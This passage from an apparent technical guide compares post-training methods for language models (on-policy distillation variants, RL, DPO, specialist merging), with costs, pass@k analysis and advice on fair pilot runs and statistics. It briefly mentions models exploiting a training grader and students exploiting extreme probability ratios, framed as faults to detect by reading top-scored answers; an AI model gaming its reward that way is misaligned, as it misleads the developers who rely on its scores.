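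**Fixed rollouts** let a program finish all sampling and teacher scoring before training begins. Lightning OPD does this after SFT on the same teacher's answers, while Semi-OPD skips the SFT stage and often matches or beats ordinary OPD when the student is already instruction-tuned. The table compares GPU hours at equal rollout limits for Semi-OPD, using the measurements of Zhao, Fu and colleagues, and at otherwise identical settings for Lightning OPD:

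| Method | Student | Teacher | OPD | Fixed rollouts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning OPD | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B | 72 | 20 | 3.6× |
| Lightning OPD | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-32B | 120 | 30 | 4.0× |
| Semi-OPD | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 2.3× |
| Semi-OPD | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 77.3 | 31.0 | 2.5× |
| Semi-OPD | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 480.0 | 63.0 | 7.6× |
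| Semi-OPD | Nemotron-Cascade-2, 30B | Its mathematics specialist | 301.4 | 66.4 | 4.5× |

Semi-OPD's best-known saving is 11.4 times, for the smallest student, but that figure comes from comparing rollouts of up to 4,000 tokens with rollouts of up to 16,000. The saving falls to 2.3 times when both have the same limit.

Lightning OPD's 30 hours consist of 10 for sampling, 4 for teacher scoring and 16 for training. The SFT stage, which the method requires, is not included. Lightning OPD also depends more than ordinary OPD on using the same teacher throughout. When Wu and colleagues switched from Qwen3-32B to QwQ-32B after SFT, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 6.8 points with Lightning OPD and by 3.7 with ordinary OPD.

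Semi-OPD's saving comes partly from being able to devote all the GPUs to one task at a time, whereas ordinary OPD divides them between sampling, scoring and training. Semi-OPD's rollouts also don't grow longer during training. Training on the same rollout repeatedly doesn't account for most of the saving, since the 100 steps in the comparison used 12,800 rollouts from a set of about 14,000 and each appeared at most once.

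Fixed rollouts also reduce the compute needed to compare teachers, because every teacher can score the same set. Having a teacher write text during training takes much more compute than having it only score text. Relay-OPD, which alternates between student and teacher generation, took about three times as many GPU hours as ordinary OPD in all four pairs that Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured.

### Software and engineering time

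Limited software support is no longer a strong objection to OPD. The Playbook listed it as a drawback because only TRL and NemoRL supported the method, but the prefix experiments used verl, Lightning OPD used slime, and Thinking Machines offers OPD through its hosted training service, Tinker. However, a hosted service can withdraw the models a team relies on. By June 2026 Tinker had retired Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B-Base and moved its distillation recipes to Qwen3.5 models.

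Very large teachers still need extra engineering. *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (Patiño, Rasul and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hugging Face added support for teachers above 100 billion parameters. A 235-billion-parameter teacher needs more than 400 gigabytes of memory, so Hugging Face moved it to a separate server. That server was slow to return probabilities because it handled requests one at a time and sent the results in a bulky format. Grouping requests cut the longest delays about tenfold, and a more compact format made the data five times smaller.

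Hugging Face's claim that training now runs up to 40 times faster is supported only by measurements of rollout generation. The old program sent prompts to the generator one at a time. The new one generates answers to all the prompts for an update together, which is still on-policy because the student doesn't change until the update. For 64 prompts, this cut generation time from 80.4 to 1.9 seconds, but for two prompts generation was only 1.9 times faster.

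The extra work of using a very large teacher may not produce a better student. Patiño and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B from teachers with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. The larger teacher scored almost 10 points higher on AIME 2025, but the two students ended up at nearly the same level. With the larger teacher, the student's score on GPQA-Diamond also fell by about 10 per cent after step 40.

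Engineering time can easily cost more than the computation it saves. At 2 dollars per GPU hour, Lightning OPD saves 90 GPU hours, worth 180 dollars, which is less than the cost of a day of an engineer's time. At the same rate, the difference between RL and OPD in Qwen3's comparison is worth about 32,000 dollars. For a single small run, a team should usually choose a method that its existing software supports, and spend engineering time on a cheaper variant only when it plans large or repeated runs.

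## Knowing each method's ceiling and combining methods

A method that needs few resources is still a poor choice if its gains level off below the result a team needs. Online DPO stops helping when the judge can no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones. On-policy distillation stops helping when the student has caught up with its teacher, and RL stops helping when the model no longer produces better answers to reinforce. Combining methods can overcome some of these limits.

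### What holds each method back

A judge can often recognise an answer better than any it could write, so online DPO can produce a model that writes better than its judge. But as the policy improves, the two answers in each pair become more alike and the judge makes more mistakes. Once it picks the better answer only half the time, its labels contain no information. A biased judge does more harm than one that guesses at random, because training continues in the direction of the bias.

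A perfect OPD run would produce a copy of the teacher, but most students of larger teachers fall well short. Yang and colleagues distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into two smaller models that answer without long reasoning. On four mathematics competitions, the teacher averaged 59.7 per cent, the 4-billion-parameter student 42.6 per cent and the 1.7-billion-parameter student 23.1 per cent.

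RL is not limited by a teacher's ability. A program can check a solution that its programmers could never have found, so in principle a model can surpass everyone who helped to train it. But RL can only reinforce solutions that the model samples, and online DPO has the same limit because both answers in a pair come from the policy. OPD may avoid this limit, because a teacher can correct each step of a solution that the student would never have completed alone.

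### Counting what a model can solve at all

Researchers test for new ability with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 83 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. If training only makes solutions the starting model can already find more likely, the trained model leads on a single attempt and the starting model catches up as the number of attempts grows. If training adds new ability, the trained model should keep some of its lead.

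The trained model can even fall behind. Suppose a test has two problems. Training raises the success rate on the easier one from 30 to 50 per cent but lowers it on the harder one from 1 to 0.1 per cent. The average over both problems changes as follows:

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 25.1% |
| 8 | 51.0% | 50.2% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 61.3% |

With one attempt, the gain on the easier problem outweighs the loss on the harder one. With 256 attempts, both models almost certainly solve the easier problem, so only the loss on the harder one affects the comparison.

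A large k also makes success by lucky guessing more likely. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. A correct final answer among a thousand attempts is therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone checks the reasoning.

### Whether RL adds new ability

Yue and colleagues (2025) made pass@k central to this debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that RL-trained models do better with few attempts, but their base models often catch up when both have many. On this view, RL makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones.

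*ProRL*, an Nvidia study from the same year, disputes this as a general rule. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and reported that the model then solved some tasks on which the starting model failed on every attempt. Both findings may be right, because short runs on familiar mathematics leave less room for new skills than long runs on tasks the model handles badly.

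The distinction also depends on how many attempts the starting model is allowed. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to 30 per cent, the starting model had only a 2.5 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. On a strict reading, the model already had the ability, but nobody could have used it at that rate.

### Whether distillation adds new ability

Wang and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation (OPD) speeds up the search for solutions but doesn't raise the student's ceiling, even though the teacher knows things the student doesn't. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and five larger teachers, with up to 32 billion parameters. OPD gave a clear advantage up to about 64 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained student did almost as well as both the distilled models and one trained with GRPO.

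Cui and colleagues, whose other experiment ended in repetitive answers, audited two successful runs more closely. The student was R1-Distill-1.5B, and the teachers were its RL-trained descendants JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR. Each model answered 90 AIME problems 256 times. For every problem only a distilled student had solved, they drew another 768 answers from the student as it was before this distillation. They also read the relevant solutions to remove correct answers with invalid reasoning and restore valid ones the verifier had missed.

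With extra attempts, the untrained student solved every problem that either distilled student solved. It solved 73 in total, while the distilled students solved 65 and 63. This difference doesn't show that OPD destroyed abilities, because the distilled students didn't get extra attempts.

Distillation made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve before training. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the success rate rose on 90.6 per cent of those problems, and the average rise across all of them was 22.6 points. Accuracy on a single attempt went from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent, close to the teacher's 39.3. Since both teachers were RL-trained copies of the student, they may have had few abilities that the student lacked. The audit is therefore better evidence about this kind of teacher than about larger ones.

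Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, found lasting gains outside mathematics. They trained eight pairs of student and teacher, and OPD raised single-attempt accuracy in all of them. The table gives pass@k at the largest number of attempts, which was 1,024 for mathematics and facts and between 128 and 512 for code:

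| Task | Student | Teacher | Before OPD | After OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base after GRPO | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| Mathematics | R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 87.5% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL on mathematics | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Code | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 52.3% | 59.5% |
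| Code | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL on code | 52.3% | 70.1% |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-RL-RAR | 29.1% | 38.0% |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | SESA-8B-search | 29.1% | 37.6% |

On one set of short programming problems, the lead grew from 2.3 points at one attempt to 18.8 at 512. It should have shrunk if OPD only made solutions the model could already produce more likely.

The choice of student may explain as much of the pattern as the task does, since all five pairs that gained used the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B and all three that lost used another student. But mathematics still differed from code and facts when Ge and colleagues looked at each test separately. OPD raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@1,024 in 10 of 16 combinations of teacher and mathematics test, and this happened with every mathematics teacher. It happened in none of the 16 combinations for code and facts. With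 a second set of training data, it happened in 12 of 16 combinations for mathematics and again in none for code and facts.

The gains on factual questions are harder to interpret, because a student that varies its guesses more will find more right answers in 1,024 attempts even if it has learned no facts.

Ge and colleagues also show that these losses can occur even when the teacher is more accurate than the student on every problem. An update that improves the student on one problem can make it worse on another, because both depend on the same parameters. A student that matched such a teacher exactly would improve at every k, but real runs stop before reaching an exact match.

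A team can estimate a teacher's effect before training. Ge and colleagues sample answers from the untrained student, mark them as correct or wrong, and measure which of two teachers favors the correct ones more strongly. Their score resembles informativeness, but it weights each problem by how much it matters at the chosen number of attempts, k. When k is large, the weight falls mostly on problems that the student rarely solves. The score identified the better teacher in 148 of 177 comparisons.

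For a product that gives each user one answer, single-attempt accuracy matters most, and both RL and OPD improve it. Pass@k at large k matters if a verifier will choose among many attempts, or if the team plans further RL, which needs rare successes to build on. These studies don't cover online DPO. It probably has a similar effect to RL, since it also reinforces the policy's own samples, and it reduced their variety in Meta's mathematics runs.

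### Passing the teacher

Yang and colleagues found a way to push a student beyond its teacher. Their method, ExOPD, treats OPD as RL and multiplies the reward, the log-ratio of teacher to reference model, by a factor λ greater than 1. The best policy then satisfies, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$\log\pi=\log\pi_T+(\lambda-1)\,(\log\pi_T-\log\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_T is the teacher and π_ref is usually the student before training. The student copies the teacher and then goes further in the direction in which the teacher differs from the reference.

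In the shirt problem, the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.9. The student's target is 0.90 with λ = 1, 0.96 with λ = 1.25 and 0.98 with λ = 1.5. But the method also exaggerates the teacher's mistakes. If RL had made the teacher more likely to answer 16.50, a higher λ would push the student further towards that answer.

They tested ExOPD on Qwen3-4B without long reasoning, using copies of the same model that they had trained with RL as teachers:

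| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher for the subject | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| OPD | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |
| One student with both teachers, OPD | 46.4% | 60.6% |
| One student with both teachers, ExOPD | 47.7% | 62.0% |

Another 100 steps of RL raised the teacher's mathematics score to 46.9 per cent, while ExOPD reached 48.0 per cent in 50 steps, so the teacher hadn't simply stopped training too soon.

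The student beats the teacher by only one or two points, and only when λ is modest. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student exploiting tokens with extreme probability ratios. Answers also grew longer as λ increased.

ExOPD also helped students much smaller than their teacher, but they remained far below it. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, it raised the 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6 to 45.3 per cent and the 1.7-billion-parameter student from 23.1 to 25.4. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, using the teacher's earlier version as the reference improved results further, though few outside developers have access to that version. A student that beats its teacher on a single attempt does not necessarily solve more problems when given many attempts. When Ge and colleagues tested ExOPD and four other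 forms of OPD, several produced students that scored below the untrained student at 1,024 attempts.

### Using a teacher and a reward in the same run

One reason to combine RL with on-policy distillation (OPD) is that a verifier can keep rewarding improvement after the student has learned what its teacher can offer, but the result depends on how a team combines the two signals. In the study that introduced Distilled RL, Wang, Li and colleagues gave the OPD and RL losses equal weight, and accuracy declined late in training. They suggest that OPD quickly locks the student into a policy that the reward can't easily change.

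Distilled RL uses the teacher only to divide credit among the tokens of correct answers. It computes the ratio of the teacher's probability for each token to the student's, caps extreme ratios, and rescales them so that their geometric mean over the answer is 1. It then multiplies each token's RL advantage by the resulting weight. Wrong answers get the ordinary RL penalty, because applying the weights there would most penalize the tokens that the teacher favors most.

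If the student correctly answers "It costs 30 dollars", it might give the four tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.90, while the teacher gives them 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95. Ordinary GRPO would reward all four tokens equally. Distilled RL gives "30" a weight of 2.24 and the others between 0.71 and 0.85, so the token that determines whether the answer is correct gets about half the total weight.

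With an RL-trained 8-billion-parameter teacher, Distilled RL raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average over ten mathematics tests from 46.3 to 59.0 per cent. It beat on-policy distillation by 1.7 to 4.7 points on three students, with the biggest lead on the student from a different model family. The method's designers ran the comparison, and every student had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

### Spending scarce labels on the teacher

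Sang and colleagues argue that a team with a few thousand checkable problems and a small model to deploy should use the problems to train a larger teacher and then distill it into the small model, instead of running RL on the small model directly, as teams normally do. The larger model solves more of the problems and so learns more from each, and distillation gives the small model feedback on every token.

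Their main experiment used about 17,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. The distilled students first trained on the teacher's answers and then went through OPD:

| Route to the 1.7-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| GRPO on the student, with four times the compute | 76.1% | 20.1% | 17.3% |
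| Distillation from an 8B model without extra training | 71.5% | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Distillation from the 8B model after SFT | 76.9% | 22.1% | 17.6% |
| Distillation from the 8B model after GRPO | 79.3% | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| Distillation from a 14B model after GRPO | 78.6% | 24.6% | 20.8% |
| Distillation from a 1.7B model after GRPO | 76.5% | 20.6% | 17.1% |

A larger teacher gave the best results when it had been trained with RL and the worst when it had not, worse even than using no teacher. The teacher's size also mattered, since an RL-trained copy of the student gave almost no gain over direct GRPO. But the 14-billion-parameter teacher did no better overall than the 8-billion-parameter one, so Sang and colleagues recommend the smallest teacher that clearly outperforms the student.

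The teacher can be prepared with SFT instead of RL. SFT on answers from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger outside model, produced more than two-thirds of GRPO's improvement on MATH-500. A team without a verifier could therefore still gain from training its teacher if it has good example answers.

Both steps of the distillation helped. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, skipping the warm-up on the teacher's answers lowered the MATH-500 score by 1.7 points, and skipping OPD lowered it by 3.3.

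**Later RL on the student.** Sang and colleagues also split the problems in half and used the first half for the teacher and the distillation, which brought the student to 75.4 per cent on MATH-500. GRPO on the second half then raised the score to 78.5, while the same number of GRPO updates on the first half raised it only to 75.7. The student therefore benefited from new problems rather than more training. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher, the score rose similarly, from 76.3 to 78.7.

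Using all the problems for both the teacher and the distillation still did slightly better, at 79.3 per cent compared with 78.5. The difference is about one standard error, so a team can choose whichever is easier. Keeping back some problems is attractive when RL on the teacher is the main expense.

**Replications.** The same order appeared with Llama models and, less clearly, in code generation. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short programming problems:

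| Student and teacher | Test | Direct GRPO | Untrained teacher | RL-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B and 70B | MATH-500 | 59.8% | 55.4% | 62.1% |
| Llama 8B and 70B | AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 8.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | HumanEval | 87.9% | 87.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | MBPP | 83.5% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

In code, the difference between the untrained teacher and direct GRPO was small enough to be due to chance. The standard errors cover only variation between test problems. Sang and colleagues don't report variation between repeated training runs, which could be larger.

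The Qwen3-1.7B results also call for caution because all the scores are low. The released model scores 48.3 per cent on AIME 2024 in its long-reasoning mode, almost twice the best result here. The experiment probably used a mode or version without long reasoning, so it compares the routes only in that setting and doesn't show the best way to build a small reasoning model.

Using an 8-billion-parameter teacher took about 200 GPU hours, compared with 50 for direct GRPO, plus 1.5 million teacher rollouts. Giving direct GRPO four times the computation added only 0.2 points on MATH-500, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. For a model this small, 200 GPU hours probably cost less than collecting more labelled problems. If labels are plentiful and computation is scarce, direct GRPO is more economical.

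### Merging RL-trained specialists

Developers of large models need different rewards and settings for RL on mathematics, software and conversation, and training for one skill can damage another. Many of them therefore now merge separate specialist models through on-policy distillation.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes multi-teacher on-policy distillation in three stages. SFT first gives the model a broad foundation. RL then turns copies of this model into specialists, one for each subject. Finally, the SFT model answers prompts from every subject, and the matching specialist scores each answer token by token.

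They compared this with other ways of combining skills, all starting from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first three columns average the tests in each subject, and the last gives the average share of the gap between the SFT model and the specialists that each method closed:

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 0% |
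| Separate specialists | 59.2% | 87.0% | 51.2% | 100% |
| RL on all subjects together | 58.2% | 84.8% | 48.8% | 88% |
| RL on one subject after another | 55.2% | 86.5% | 47.8% | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 57.5% | 87.2% | 45.8% | 82% |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 53.7% | 71.3% | 39.6% | 33% |
| Sum of the specialists' weight changes | 56.7% | 87.0% | 48.8% | 86% |
| OPD from the specialists | 58.4% | 85.9% | 50.4% | 94% |

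OPD came first overall and lost little in any subject, but it led RL on all subjects together by only 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6 points. The researchers ran the 500-task software test once, so a difference of 1.6 points, or eight tasks, could be chance.

The practical advantages may matter more than the score. OPD reached its final level after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples in instruction following and software, while joint RL needed 150,000 or more in each. These counts exclude the RL used to train the specialists. But separate teams can train specialists in parallel with settings suited to each, and if one run fails, only that specialist has to start again.

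The process can also be repeated. Ma and colleagues used the merged model as the starting point for new specialists in mathematics and instruction following, then merged those. The new merged model closed 99 per cent of the original gap, up from 94 per cent.

A stronger outside teacher did much worse than a specialist from the same origin. Replacing the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B lowered the merged model's AIME 2026 score from 65.3 to 51.6 per cent, below the SFT model's 54.5. With the outside teacher, scoring its 64 most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one made training collapse within about 18 steps. Both ways of scoring worked with the original specialist.

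### What the large-model reports measure

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes Xiaomi's use of this method on a model with 309 billion parameters. Its comparison covers 12 tests, including these:

| Test | Before OPD | Best teacher | After OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 (RL) | 94.1 |
| HMMT, competition mathematics | 76.9 | 82.6 (RL) | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77.5 | 82.6 (RL) | 83.2 |
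| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 67.8 | 74.2 (RL) | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench, customer-service agents | 75.9 | 79.6 (RL) | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp, web research | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

On the six tests where an RL-trained specialist was the best teacher, the student gained 2.6 to 7.5 points and finished within two points of that specialist. On BrowseComp, where the best teacher came from SFT, the student closed less than a third of the gap to that teacher. This fits the finding that RL-trained teachers are easier to learn from, though one test isn't enough to establish it. The student's creative writing got worse even though its teacher for that task was an unchanged copy of the student.

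The model finished slightly above several teachers, but OPD may not be the only cause, because Xiaomi by default adds an ordinary RL advantage from an outcome reward to the teacher's score for each token. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the model's successor, MiMo-V2.5, uses the same addition so that no single teacher limits the student.

Other developers use OPD in different places:

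- **DeepSeek.** *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that OPD entirely replaced the stage in which the previous model had learned all subjects together through RL. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty. This may avoid the instability that Hugging Face met when it trained SmolLM3's brief and long-reasoning modes together.
- **GLM-5.** Its developers ran several stages of RL in sequence, which wore away earlier skills. As *GLM-5* (2026) explains, they finished with OPD from the checkpoints saved at the end of the earlier stages, using prompts from each stage's own training data.
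- **Nvidia.** *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a pipeline of SFT, RL with verifiers and a warm-up, followed by repeated rounds of specialist training and OPD. For a later model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some test scores peaked within a few steps of OPD and then declined. The smaller Lightning model had no such stage.

Nvidia's early peaks are a reason to save checkpoints often during a merge and test every skill on each one. Adding more specialists at this stage takes little extra computation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model and notes that teacher computation doesn't grow with the number of teachers, because only one scores each answer.

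Even when every prompt went to the right specialist, *Open-MOPD* (2026) found large differences between subjects in how much a 3-billion-parameter student recovered. One cause is that the loss adds up over tokens. If a software answer has 20,000 tokens and an instruction-following answer has 500, then with equal numbers of prompts, 98 per cent of the training signal comes from software. A team should therefore balance subjects by tokens or give each answer equal weight.

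OPD may also be unnecessary for some merges. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on the teachers' answers matched multi-teacher OPD, and merging weights recovered most of the gains. In the paper's own experiments with models for text and images, merging weights closed 67 per cent of the gap to the specialists before any distillation. Ma and colleagues found that adding up the specialists' weight changes closed 86 per cent of the gap, although simple averaging closed only 33 per cent. Merging weights takes almost no computation, so it is worth trying before building a multi-teacher system.

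### Where DPO still fits

DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash are trained with SFT, then RL, then OPD, without a DPO stage. For open-ended tasks, where developers once relied on preference pairs, both use RL with a language model that grades answers against a rubric. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy itself is the grader, and RL trains it both to answer and to grade.

Open projects with smaller budgets still use DPO. Hugging Face used a variant of it for SmolLM3, and the research institute Ai2 placed it between SFT and RL in its Olmo 3 models. It makes sense as an inexpensive way to improve a model before RL, especially when a team can build pairs from a strong and a weak model without labelling them. Both projects used fixed pairs, so they don't show whether online DPO would do better at the same stage.

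## Testing the choice in a pilot run

Before starting a full run, a team can check how often the student already succeeds, how well each candidate teacher matches it, and what kind of answer the grader rewards. The same set of rollouts can be used for all three checks. Sampling 16 attempts at each of 300 prompts gives 4,800 rollouts, about 0.05 per cent of the number in JustRL's first run.

The tests used to choose among the methods should be ready before the pilot run starts. Hugging Face started post-training SmolLM3 before many of its tests were ready and later called this a mistake. It also advises removing training prompts that share word sequences with test problems, because exposure to the answers during training could otherwise raise the scores.

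### How often the student succeeds

The team grades all 16 attempts at each prompt and counts the prompts that have both passes and failures, since GRPO and online DPO with a verifier learn only from those. About half the problems in Koyluoglu's pool had both, and GRPO still improved the model. If nearly every attempt fails, the student first needs easier prompts, SFT or distillation, and if nearly every attempt passes, it needs harder prompts.

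The share of mixed prompts across the pool is more reliable than the result for any single prompt, because the student has a one in twenty chance of failing all 16 attempts at a problem it solves 17 per cent of the time.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this check. It applied RL to checkpoints saved during pre-training and found that those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. This is partly because models that start out better stay better, so pass@k before RL predicts the final pass@k better than it predicts the gain.

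A pool can have plenty of mixed prompts and still lack the skill that the team wants to teach. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small models playing a puzzle game. The usual tool sometimes stopped working, and the model had to learn to switch to another. If a single attempt switches and wins with probability q, the expected number of useful groups in a run is

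$$E=\sum_{\text{groups}}\big[1-(1-q)^{N}\big]$$

where N is the number of attempts per group. Half of the runs learned to switch when E was about 35, one in ten when it was about 10, and nine in ten when it was about 80. For a skill that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight has a 0.8 per cent chance of including a success. Reaching 35 then takes about 4,400 groups, or 69 steps of 64 prompts.

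These thresholds come from one study of an artificial game, with models of at most 85 million parameters, and some changes to the training settings doubled or tripled the number of groups needed. At best, they indicate the order of magnitude. Near the threshold, runs with the same settings could end in complete success or complete failure, so one failed pilot is weak evidence against RL. The researchers continued 30 failed runs, and 21 of them later succeeded. Dividing a fixed budget among several short runs is a poor alternative, since only three of ten attempts succeeded with eight fresh starts, compared with nine of ten when the same budget went to one long run.

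### Whether a teacher fits

A team can use the same rollouts to measure the overlap ratio between the student's most likely next tokens and each teacher's. Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that Semi-OPD, the version of on-policy distillation (OPD) with fixed rollouts, did clearly better than OPD when the overlap was below 64 per cent and about as well when it was above 69 per cent. Both figures are for the top 64 tokens, so a team shouldn't apply them to a different number of top tokens. They also come from only one study, which was on mathematics.

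Neither overlap nor a benchmark score shows whether the student can learn anything new from the teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues used R1-Distill-7B to teach JustRL-1.5B, which had scored slightly lower than the teacher. The student fell back to roughly its level before RL.

A short trial gives better evidence about which teacher to use. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) distilled several teachers into a 1.7-billion-parameter base model for science and tool use. The best results came from teachers whose overlap with the student started moderate and rose substantially during training. Overlap that stays flat in a trial is a reason to try another teacher.

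### What the grader rewards

People should then read the answers that the grader scores highest, because training will produce more like them. If 50 such answers to different prompts are all sound, the true share of bad ones is probably below 6 per cent. In distillation the teacher is the grader, so people should read answers from the top 10 per cent by average teacher score. Cui and colleagues found long, repetitive text in this group, and such text later came to dominate the run's output.

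Reading the model's responses also catches faults that tests miss. An early version of SmolLM3 had reasonable test scores but ignored requests to play a character such as a pirate. A bug had deleted the custom instructions from every training example, and fixing it left the scores unchanged.

| Result | What it points to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Many prompts have passes and failures | RL, or online DPO on passing and failing answers | How both methods compute updates |
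| Nearly every attempt fails | Easier prompts, SFT or distillation first | How both methods compute updates |
| Fewer than about 10 useful groups expected for a rare skill | Too early for RL | One study, artificial game |
| Top-64 overlap below about 64% | Semi-OPD, if the student is instruction-tuned | One study, mathematics |
| Top-64 overlap above about 69% | OPD, or Semi-OPD to save computation | One study, mathematics |
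| Highest-scoring answers are sound | Online DPO or RL with this grader | Direct inspection |
| Highest-scoring answers exploit the grader | Repairing the grader; offline DPO if human preference labels exist | One study of a learned reward model, two model sizes |

### Making the comparison fair

If two methods pass the checks, a pilot should give each the same GPU hours, including any hours spent training a teacher. It should use the model the team intends to deploy. Hugging Face almost never substitutes another base model in post-training experiments, because the results depend too much on the model. It saves computation by using smaller datasets.

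Each method also needs its own learning rate. For preference training, Hugging Face recommends trying values 5 to 20 times smaller than the SFT learning rate. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* went beyond the learning rate and also searched for a better teacher before concluding that GRPO made better use of computation than on-policy distillation.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) is a good example to follow. It compared GRPO with a simpler method that samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with SFT. Both methods used the same prompts and verifier, and the researchers set their predictions and criterion for success before the first run. GRPO led by 10.9 points on the main test, averaged over three training runs per method. It still led when the researchers treated cut-off answers in the way least favourable to it. On unfamiliar problems, that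 treatment eliminated GRPO's lead, so they drew no conclusion about those problems.

The final scores should come from a grader that was not used in training, such as hidden tests, human raters or a model from another family. Otherwise a method may score highest only because it exploits the training grader best.

A pilot can also stop too soon. In the four-teacher experiment by Wang and colleagues, students of the two teachers trained without RL improved fastest on MATH-500 at first, but soon levelled off on harder problems. The student that ended up best started more slowly. The pilot should therefore include a hard test and continue until scores begin to level off.

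The more variants you test, the more likely it is that at least one will look better by chance. If 20 variants are no better than the original and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking significantly better, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* corrected for this when it tested 20 variants of DPO.

### Why 30 problems are too few

AIME has 30 problems a year. If a model solves 70 per cent of them with one attempt each, the standard error across problems is

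$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{30}}\approx 0.084$$

or about 8 points. A 95 per cent interval therefore runs from roughly 54 to 86 per cent. For two models tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points, so only a gap of about 23 points would be significant. Detecting a gap of 5 points in this way would take around 650 problems.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of this error. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and averaging more attempts reduces it. Data noise arises because another set of questions could have been easier or harder, and more attempts at the same questions don't reduce it. Comparing both models question by question on the same set removes much of the data noise.

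A made-up case shows why a team needs both remedies. Suppose the old model always solves half of the problems and solves the rest 40 per cent of the time, for an average of 70. The new one raises the 40 to 50, for an average of 75. The standard error of this 5-point gain on 30 problems depends on the test:

| Comparison | One attempt per problem | 64 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems for each model | 11.5 points | 7.2 points |
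| Same problems, compared in pairs | 9.1 points | 1.5 points |

Only the last design can detect the gain. Real gains vary more from problem to problem, so the true error would be larger than 1.5 points. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, using both pairing and averaging cuts the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

To run the paired test, the team averages each model's attempts on each problem and subtracts one average from the other. It then redraws the list of problems thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and counts how often the average difference changes sign. Even this test may not show which model is better on AIME. *KACE* (2026) reports paired tests with three runs per method on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Its own method came first, but the paper does not claim statistical significance.

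Testing one model many times also doesn't show what a second training run would produce, as *Projected Distillation* (2026) points out. A team that can't do three training runs per method should at least repeat the training run for the winning method.

### Warning signs during training

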